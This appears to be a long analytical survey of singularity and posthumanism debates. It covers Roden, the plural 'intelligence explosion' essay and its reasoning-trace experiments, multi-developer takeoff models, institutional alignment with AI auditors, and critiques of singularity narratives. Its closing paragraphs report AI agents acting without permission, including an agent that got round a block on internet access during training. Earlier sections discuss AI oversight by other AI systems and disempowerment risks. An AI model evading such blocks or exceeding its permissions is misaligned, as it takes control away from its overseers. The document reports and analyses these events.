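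This makes the thesis nearly useless for forecasting, as Roden more or less accepts. It gives no date, no probability and no measure of progress. But he may exaggerate our ignorance. We can predict some things about posthumans without understanding them, just as the spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves. If posthumans maintain themselves, they need energy and materials, which people may also need. Roden later questioned whether every posthuman would maintain itself in any familiar sense, but even a being that constantly rebuilt itself would need energy to do so.

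The difficulty of valuing posthumans is more serious. Following Vinge, Roden suggests that some posthumans might have experiences but no lasting self. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed that a swarm of mobile units could have such impersonal experiences. Liberal ethics gives great weight to a person's ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. It is hard to see how to apply that to a being that doesn't experience itself as having a life.

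Roden calls the resulting dilemma the posthuman impasse. People have a duty to assess what their technology may produce, but they may be unable to assess radically alien beings, and it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility of such beings. In 2013 he thought the impasse could be resolved. He denied that posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle, since that would require a fixed limit on human understanding, which is the kind of essence he rejects. The technology that created posthumans might also create go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

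By 2018 Roden was less confident. He imagined a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure. If beliefs and desires depend on an agent's physical state but cannot be inferred from it, this agent could never work out what it would believe or want after rewriting itself. It would therefore have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and Roden argues that people could not use them to interpret it either. He admits that such an agent may be impossible in a world like ours. The last step of his argument is also doubtful, because a concept can be useful to an observer without being useful to the thing observed. For example, it helps a chess player to assume that a program wants to win, even if the program has no use for the concept of wanting.

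### The case for making posthumans

Roden's way out of the impasse is to stop trying to judge posthumans from a distance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our technology might lead to posthumans, so we have an interest in understanding and evaluating them.
2. We can't do this properly until some exist.
3. We therefore have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves.

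Roden has drawn both stronger and weaker conclusions from the disconnection thesis. In 2010 he recommended developing and testing enhancement technologies, making new kinds of art, and exploring possibilities in philosophy and fiction. A year later he called for "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration" and said that becoming posthuman was better than watching others do it, because those who changed might be able to shape the result.

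Wanting to know something is not always enough reason to find out. Someone may want to know whether a mushroom is poisonous without wanting to eat it. A critic could also say that if people refrained from making posthumans, there would be none to evaluate. Roden can reply that nobody knows which research leads to disconnection, so people could reliably avoid it only by giving up most technology.

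Roden admits that some disconnections could be very bad for people and might even lead to their rapid extinction. One could therefore object on the basis of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something that may cause serious harm. He answers that a strict version of the principle, which rules out any technology with uncertain long-term effects, would forbid almost every decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A moderate version requires reasonable evidence of harm first. But if disconnection is unpredictable, that evidence won't exist until the technology is nearly ready, so he concludes that trying to create posthumans is compatible with moderate precaution. In 2011 he also argued that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, and that we don't know it.

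Roden's objection to the strict principle is sound, but the rest of his reply is weak. He himself names an outcome bad enough to justify caution, human extinction, and we can know that it is possible without knowing how likely it is. His definition also makes the experiment unusually hard to reverse. A disconnected being can survive and reproduce without human help, so the experimenters could not end the trial by withdrawing support. They also could not evaluate the result if the being killed them.

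In his later work, Roden also thinks people can't deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the outcome, because the change could alter the values they use to judge it and even who has a say in it. In 2018 he treated this as an unresolved ethical impasse. That impasse is a better reason for small experiments than for radical ones. Researchers could learn a good deal about unfamiliar minds from systems that still need people for power and spare parts, and they could stop if they disliked what they found.

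## The case against a single superintelligent mind

Roden's posthumans would leave the worldwide network of people, institutions and machines, but Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, expect the next great rise in intelligence to happen inside it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, their essay in *Science*, accepts the idea of an intelligence explosion and claims that one has begun. But it rejects the picture of a single enormous mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else. It predicts that the explosion will come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

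### From social apes to societies of agents

Evans and colleagues start from the claim that intelligence is relational, meaning that it comes from interaction between different perspectives. Like Hayles in her account of the ship's navigators, they treat human intelligence as a property of groups, so they find it unclear what "human scale" would mean for a machine. They then argue from history:

1. Each earlier explosion of intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains.
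2. AI will develop along the same path.
3. The next explosion will therefore come from a new social unit, made up of people and AI agents.

Evans and colleagues give three kinds of evidence for the first step. Among primates, intelligence rises with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let human knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

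The primate example supports this argument poorly. It rests on Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Group life may explain why brains grew, but the growth still improved individual brains. Language and writing are better evidence, since human brains hardly changed between the invention of writing and the start of computer programming.

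The second step is the weakest, and Evans and colleagues state it only as a condition. Our ancestors had to cooperate because they had no quick way to improve a brain. Childbirth and diet limit its size, nobody can copy it, and speech carries only a few words a second. AI developers can train a larger model, copy it within minutes and give one system the complete record of what another has done. Social organisation may still be the best way to get more out of AI, but we can't conclude this from history, because people in the past couldn't choose to improve individual minds instead.

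Evans and colleagues also cite the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to animals. In that transition, cells that had lived independently became parts of a new individual, and most could no longer live without it. If AI follows this path, a society of agents could be a stage on the way to a single mind.

Critics also argue that language models are social because they learn from what people have written for one another. The models' abilities do come from that writing, but a person who grew up among others can later work alone in a library. An AI system might likewise absorb the results of human cooperation and then need little more of it.

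### The experiment on inner debate

The essay's main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. The researchers examined reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Two of the ordinary models were close relatives of the reasoning models, allowing a fair comparison.

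Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trace and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. A phrase such as "Wait, that can't be right" counted as a conflict of perspectives. For each behaviour, the table shows how much larger the share of traces containing it was for the reasoning models, in percentage points, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace.

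| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Change of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

These differences are large even after adjusting for length, which matters because longer texts contain more of everything. The ordinary models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, seldom showed such behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 showed more of it on harder problems. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, at between 0.63 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

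Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to count and describe the voices in each trace. In one chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptical checker and a voice that recalled similar reactions. They tested this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers, and it assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Gemini can therefore distinguish the speakers in a text that has several, but this doesn't show that a reasoning trace has more than one.

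To find out whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate this activity into 32,768 features, each of which tends to become active in particular kinds of text. They then strengthened a feature that marks surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!", while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

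The gain is impressive, but two other results make it harder to interpret. Suppressing the same feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent, so the model's original ability may have depended little on inner conversation. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, so most of the gain seems specific to the surprise marker. A model that writes "Oh!" more often may also recheck its work more often. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits explain about a fifth of the gain, though that figure depends on Gemini having counted those habits correctly.

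Their training experiments are more persuasive. They rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy at Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Although they hadn't rewarded it for doing so, the model also began to question itself and contrast different approaches, and by step 120 it was referring to itself as "we".

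In a further test, some models first learned from dialogues and others from monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version of Qwen solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles and the monologue version 28 per cent. For a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. But a Qwen model without this preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so the dialogues helped Qwen learn faster without raising its final score.

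### A society or a style

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the traces record a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion. In the essay, Evans and colleagues claim more confidently that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 on hard problems. The experiments don't establish this, because the causal tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on an arithmetic game. For the full-size reasoning models, the evidence linking conversation to accuracy is only statistical.

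Jack Clark of Anthropic went further in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He wrote that such findings amount to language models "becoming alive", in the limited sense that they must represent other perspectives or minds to solve hard problems.

The model seems better described as one system with a conversational style than as a society. Members of a society know different things, want different things and can act separately. The voices in a trace all come from the same model, draw on the same text and can't hide information from one another. A single novelist can write a convincing quarrel among five characters, and the quarrel may even help the novelist think. People working alone on arithmetic also say "no, wait" to themselves.

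If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 68 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting does not improve their accuracy. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) claims that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a lone "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. That could be true only if the agents' errors differed enough to cancel out.

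Running many separate agents doesn't guarantee such differences. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites earlier research in which leaderless populations of agents developed collective biases, and other work linking dense communication to premature agreement on scientific ideas. Agents built on one model could also share its blind spots, like the copies of Ava.

Kim and colleagues still made the important finding that training a model to get the right answer can produce something like an argument without anyone designing it. This suggests that arguing with oneself is a good way to reason. But if a single system can argue with itself, the finding is not evidence against a single superintelligent mind, and it may even suggest how to build one.

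### Large models as cultural and social technologies

A year before the essay, Evans co-wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which denied that large models are agents and compared them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. On this view, a model is no more likely than a library catalogue to become a rival mind.

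The comparison explains why a model trained to do well on average is most accurate in situations common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Farrell and colleagues feared this could make culture more uniform. As one remedy, they suggested "society-like" ecologies in which different models debate, an idea that became central to the 2026 essay.

The two papers don't fit together easily. In the first, Evans and his co-authors wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger won't change this. In the second, he and his co-authors wrote about many interacting minds, most of them non-biological. He could reconcile the two by distinguishing the model from an agent that someone builds with it, as a legal code differs from a judge who applies it. But this would weaken the first paper's complaint that talk of superintelligent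 agents is a distraction, because companies now build agents from these models, including the ones that acted without permission in 2026.

Two members of the 2025 team, Farrell and Shalizi, have kept closer to the original position. In *AI as social technology* (2026), they still call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In their view, the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is a further stage of it. They think forecasters should study how AI changes existing institutions, because both AI and institutions simplify the world and leave things out.

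In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators could then mix good wheat with poorer wheat until the mixture only just reached the higher grade, and the farmers lost money. An AI system that grades job applicants or loans could create similar winners and losers without being superintelligent. This comparison describes well what AI does inside institutions today, but it is little help in judging whether AI systems could come to do research without people, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

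### Two developers who run away together

Burtsev shows mathematically that AI progress need not be slower with many developers than with one runaway machine. In his model of a single developer, an improvement leads to larger ones only if the reproduction number is above 1. With several developers, each improvement can also help the others, through published methods, shared software or staff who change jobs. Burtsev represents these effects in a matrix, a table in which each row shows how much one developer gains from its own improvements and from everyone else's.

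Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and that each also passes on 0.4 to the other. The rows of the matrix are (0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7). The next table shows the effects of an improvement of size 1 by the first developer, treating development as a series of separate cycles.

| Cycle | If the first developer were alone | First developer | Second developer | Both together |
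|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

The effect would die away if the first developer worked alone, but with both developers it grows by 10 per cent a cycle and doubles in a little over seven cycles. The growth factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the rate at which the whole system grows once it settles into a steady pattern. Burtsev shows that any such network amplifies improvements when the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

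More developers can make the threshold easier to reach. With two developers, each must pass on more than 0.3 to the other, but with four, it is enough for each to pass on slightly more than 0.1 to each of the others. This assumes that the developers make different improvements. Rival laboratories often discover the same thing at about the same time, which leaves them nothing to pass on.

Burtsev also simulated three kinds of research network. In the first, closed laboratories share little and the leader has a reproduction number of exactly 1. In the second, an open ecosystem, every developer has a reproduction number below 1, but they share a lot and put in 20 per cent less effort than the closed laboratories. In the third, rival blocs of countries put in 20 per cent more effort, but ideas take longer to travel between them.

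| Network | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 9.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 9.0 years | 13.4 years | 4.4 years |

Burtsev chose all these settings for illustration, so the results can't show that openness would be faster in practice. They do show that spreading research over many developers doesn't necessarily prevent a runaway process. Spreading it does make it harder for one project to dominate, because rivals soon benefit from whatever the leader finds. A takeoff involving many developers could therefore be both faster and less concentrated, which would reduce the risk of a single all-powerful system but leave people less time to respond.

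### Institutional alignment

Evans and colleagues want to make a plural world safe through what they call institutional alignment. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies can function without everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because the judge, the attorney and the jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

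Agents would need similar roles and protocols for handing over tasks and verifying the results, and they would need to check one another. In one of the essay's examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. In another, a court's AI examines whether the government's AI assesses risks constitutionally. People would hold some of the roles, and no system, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

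This proposal addresses a gap in testing models one at a time. Two pricing agents might each pass every test and still learn to keep prices high once they trade in the same market. An outside auditor watching the market could notice this behavior, which a developer examining either agent alone would miss.

But the courtroom comparison leaves out a judge's conscience, reputation and fear of prison, none of which a written role supplies. Checks also need to be independent. If two auditors each miss a tenth of all violations independently, together they miss one in a hundred. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same tenth. Governments could easily end up with auditors that share a model, since only a few companies make the most capable ones.

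Evans and colleagues expect there will eventually be trillions of agents, and it is also hard to see how people would keep up with them. One trillion would mean 125 agents for every person alive. If each agent referred one decision an hour to a human, everyone on Earth would have to make a decision about every 29 seconds without sleeping. In practice, people would have to check a small sample or let other AI systems do most of the checking.

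People subject to checks also learn to evade them. Farrell and Shalizi describe how Chinese provincial officials manipulated the economic statistics that the central government used to judge them. They expect this contest between officials and the central government to continue if language models write the reports. Institutional alignment therefore seems more useful as an addition to work on individual agents' goals than as a replacement for it. Rules of procedure can restrain a dishonest lawyer, but they would not help much if the judge, both lawyers and the jury all wanted the same wrong verdict.

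### Collectives that nobody directs

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a corporation or state has a collective agency that no member can fully control. They offer this as a model for what people and agents might build together, but it is also the best reason not to be reassured by the idea of many minds instead of one. Farrell and Shalizi write that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies have grown into vast systems that are often indifferent to the people in them and sometimes hostile to their interests, although they have no intentions.

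In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A system like this can do enormous harm when each official merely passes on the number that is safest to report. Human institutions at least depend on people to work for them, but a society made up mostly of AI agents might not, which is the danger in gradual disempowerment.

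Defenders of the intelligence explosion can also reply that it doesn't require a single mind. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a collective form, made up of many lesser intellects, and his singleton could be a world government. Chan and colleagues imagine a workforce equivalent to millions of researchers. If a million cooperating agents designed better agents at an increasing pace, that would be the feedback loop Good described. The essay is a sound objection to the popular image of a single superintelligent machine, but it doesn't refute the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

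This weakens the charge that the single-mind picture misdirects policy. Evans and colleagues write that it leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist", but they don't name any such policy. Their criticism could apply to some rules. For example, a law that covered only the largest models would miss millions of small agents that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Other measures would be useful whether a government faces one mind or a billion. These include recording how much AI research the agents do, limiting what they can access and making sure that people can shut them down.

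## The singularity as a story: religion, interests and effects on policy

Evans and colleagues complain that the picture of a single mind misdirects policy. Their complaint is about how a forecast affects the people who hear it, which it can do whether or not it is true. For example, if enough people hear that a bank will fail and withdraw their savings, the bank fails. Scholars of religion and political critics have studied the singularity in this way, asking where the story comes from, whom it helps and what it leads companies and governments to do.

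### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, published the book *Apocalyptic AI* in 2010. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, an article from the same year, Geraci (2010) argues that Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular science books repeat the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation, even though most writers of this kind reject the God of those texts.

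| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | evil forces make good people suffer | minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die with the body |
| What will end it, soon | God's victory | machines of transcendent intelligence |
| The new body | glorified and angelic | a robot, then software |
| The new world | a kingdom free of evil | cyberspace, then a thinking universe |
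| Why it is certain | God's plan | the course of evolution |

Both versions also promise to bring back the dead. In the AI version, Moravec and Kurzweil expect future computers to simulate them. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that both versions have two stages. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed. In Apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

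The comparison fits these two writers well but the academic arguments less well. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes no new body or resurrection. Chalmers allows that a war or a decision to stop could prevent each of his steps, whereas nothing can prevent an event that God has ordained.

Geraci studies the story's influence rather than its accuracy. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on the field. He probably overstates their influence, since Congress also had ordinary economic reasons to spend the money. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA campus with funding from Google, is a clearer example of the story's influence. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, which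 used Kurzweil's books as textbooks.

The story seems to have had less influence on engineering. Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, and many people there told him they had never discussed such claims before. Japan also developed robots without an apocalyptic story about them. Some Japanese factories invited Shinto priests to perform rituals when the first industrial robots arrived, which Geraci takes as evidence that a culture can give robots a religious meaning without expecting them to end the world.

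### Whether belief in the singularity is faith

In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles, both of which concern events that are important, unseen and distant in time. They looked for a deductive argument or empirical evidence strong enough to justify belief in the singularity, found neither, and concluded that believers are "fideists", people who rely on faith. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

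One of their targets was Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. Mathematicians have described imaginary computers that can complete infinitely many steps. If human minds worked like that and AI systems remained ordinary computers, AI could never reach human level, so the premise isn't certain. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the singularity idea, replied that decades of cognitive science suggest the brain does nothing an ordinary computer couldn't do in principle.

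Vinge's more useful reply was that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics, and that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* also pointed out that Bringsjord set out to debunk arguments for the singularity. People who hold a belief because of arguments, even bad ones, aren't relying on faith.

Bringsjord's standard is also too high for any forecast. Suppose someone gives each of Chalmers's three steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the steps before it succeed. The chance of superintelligence is then about 51 per cent. A person could reasonably prepare for it at those odds, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The charge of faith does fit anyone who names a date and would not change their mind whatever happened.

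### What a religious shape can show

Geraci and Robinson's symposium came out of a conference held in Bedford, England, on land that the Panacea Society had believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. The society's last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return and join her there. A physicist in 1950 who feared that nuclear war would destroy civilisation, perhaps soon, had a similar expectation, but could point to bombs that had already exploded.

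A forecast's resemblance to religion is therefore not evidence that it is false, and critics who rely on that resemblance can be badly wrong. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) called the singularity a church for engineers and claimed that believing in "even mildly human-like AI, requires considerable delusion". Within five years, millions of people were talking to chatbots. The essay may still be right that there will be no singularity, but its criticism of believers did not help predict what machines would do.

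The comparison with religion is more useful for judging how much the story's popularity counts as evidence. If people long for an end to death, many will welcome a story that promises one, whether or not it is true, so the number of believers is little evidence of whether the forecast is right. But this is no reason to distrust measurements of AI systems, which don't depend on how many people like the story.

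Geraci and Robinson report that Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the symposium, criticized Geraci's own account for ignoring the history of race and colonialism.

### Eugenics and the race to build AGI

That history is central to the best-known political critique, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace the efforts of so many companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system for almost any intellectual task, to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously).

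Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion with both of them, dates the acronym to a series that Torres edited on eugenics in the twenty-first century. Their full paper appeared in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, first developed transhumanism.
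2. The other movements have close ties to transhumanism, and many people belong to several of them.
3. They share hopes of utopia, fears of apocalypse and a preoccupation with IQ, and some leading figures have made discriminatory statements.
4. Billionaires sympathetic to these movements have given them tens of billions of dollars, which has encouraged much of the work on AGI.
5. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic tradition.

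*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, likewise traces the goal to its "normative framework", or ideas about what is good.

Shared ancestry is not enough to establish step 5. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and a hospital that uses regression to compare treatments isn't practising eugenics. The argument has to depend mostly on step 3, because that step concerns attitudes people hold now. Step 3 is evidence about the people Gebru and Torres quote, but much weaker evidence about why thousands of engineers work on AGI. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works towards AGI shares these views.

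Other critics reject the grouping. The writer Ozy Brennan objects that it treats very different philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes call the grouping a conspiracy theory that combines incompatible beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. These replies undermine the claim that there is one movement with one purpose, but they are weaker against the claim about money, since a donor can pay for AGI research without holding a consistent philosophy.

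Gebru and Torres also make two practical objections that could be right even if transhumanism had no link to eugenics. They argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays by showing it thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but there is no such list for "any task". They also argue that describing AI as a humanlike agent helps companies avoid blame for harm to workers and users. The first objection is a reason for narrow uses and careful limits on access, though people have learned to live with other general-purpose tools, including the computer.

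### Ranking people by intelligence

The philosopher Stephen Cave has written about how people have long used intelligence to decide who should rule. Plato wanted philosophers in charge. European empires later justified conquest by claiming that the conquered were less rational. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Cave suggests that this history helps explain why a superintelligent machine frightens powerful men in particular, since they have been taught that the most intelligent are entitled to rule.

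This is a good reason to distrust the step from "more intelligent" to "should be in charge", which posthumanists also reject. But it doesn't fully explain the fear, because people with little power have long had reason to fear stronger groups, whatever they thought about intelligence. The fear could also be justified even if it has a poor origin. A machine that controlled a country's electricity would be dangerous to everyone there, including people who had never ranked anyone by intelligence.

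### Alarm and doubt can both serve interests

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, writes in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that superintelligence has become a "quasi-political forecast". He thinks this forecast has little to do with scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power". In a passage that Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes, he observes that the people who warn loudest about superintelligence are the ones building it. A company's warning also advertises its product, because it implies that the company is close to making something immensely powerful.

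Doubt about superintelligence can also serve companies' interests. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies might use it as tobacco companies had used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. The tobacco companies had aimed to delay regulation by making the science look unsettled, and they did not need to win the argument to do so. Baum gave several reasons why this could work even better for AI. Many of the experts on the risk would also build the technology. Some of their employers run the social networks and search engines where the public would follow the debate. And nobody can settle the question by observation until a superintelligence exists.

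Baum found only hints of this behaviour. One was scepticism from technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, although Baum acknowledged that nobody could be sure of Zuckerberg's motives. He cited a survey of 45 AGI projects in which only two dismissed the risks. He also foresaw that companies might instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

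Someone's motive for making a claim therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true. An AI company might benefit from exaggerating the danger or from denying it, so an argument based on its interests could be used against either claim. Not all sceptics serve the companies' interests, either. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence, but thinks the attempt does damage. Tech Policy Press' *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* similarly blames misdirected investment in AI for harm to people's health and jobs.

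Social pressure can also discourage people from expressing scepticism. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist's article in Tech Policy Press, reports that people in policy discussions apologise for sounding sceptical before raising a doubt and insist they are not sceptics. If this is common, advisers express less doubt to officials than they feel.

Either story can affect policy in areas that have little to do with AI. Baum mentions a writer who cited the prospect of superintelligence as a reason not to worry about climate change. That doesn't follow, since climate change would still be a danger even if superintelligence were a larger one.

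Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answers the campaigner Andrea Miotti, who wants an international treaty to ban superintelligence. It argues that the runaway scenario is familiar because it is "a persistent trope" in science fiction, but accepts that advanced AI needs regulation. A scenario familiar from fiction can still deserve a law. Britain, for example, banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person and clones had long been common in science fiction.

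### What company leaders meant in 2026

The word "singularity" returned to the news in 2026 because heads of AI companies began using it to describe the present. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collects their statements. Sam Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added that he had been waiting for it all his life. Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January and repeated it that summer. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", though Axios does not give the context of his remark. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

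Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei don't all mean the same thing. Altman treats the singularity as a period people can already be living in, but he didn't specify in his remark what has begun. Musk's evidence was that AI is "already superhuman at many things". That is closest to Vinge's sense but sets a much lower standard, because a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Hassabis's image of foothills suggests a gradual climb that has only started. Amodei's phrase is closest to Kurzweil's curves.

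Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is Good's feedback loop. It ends by saying that AI's leaders believe the event horizon is already behind us, which is Vinge's image. Yet it reports that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. The claim that we are in the singularity was premature if it means a runaway loop, and true but much less dramatic if it means only that AI has started to help build AI.

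The speakers have an interest in the dramatic reading. Axios reports that Richard Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company that aims to automate research, and Google is backing it. Axios takes such moves as evidence that AI's leaders see something extraordinary coming. The moves are some evidence that these leaders are sincere, but they risk much less by acting on their belief when investors supply the money.

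### Inevitability and the pauses of 2026

O'Sullivan's most serious charge is that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Claims of inevitability are common in the singularity literature. Geraci writes that Moravec and Kurzweil thought technological progress would inevitably lead to the singularity, and that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggested the laws of physics might require it.

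People who fear the outcome have said similar things. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. He later changed his position, and in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. So someone can expect an explosion and still think it can be stopped.

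Believing that an outcome is inevitable can still help bring it about. Suppose two laboratories must each choose whether to pause or race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the laboratory choosing.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 7 | 4 |

Both laboratories do best if both pause, but pausing has the higher expected payoff only for a laboratory that puts the chance of its rival pausing above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If each hears that nobody will ever stop and lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, both race and get 4 instead of 10, so the story causes the race it predicted. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each laboratory would race whatever it believed about the other, and a more hopeful story would change nothing without a law or an enforceable agreement.

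Events in 2026 supported both sides. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. O'Sullivan objects to this reasoning, in which each company continues because it expects the others to.

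By August, companies were pausing some training anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run of this kind. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round a block on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

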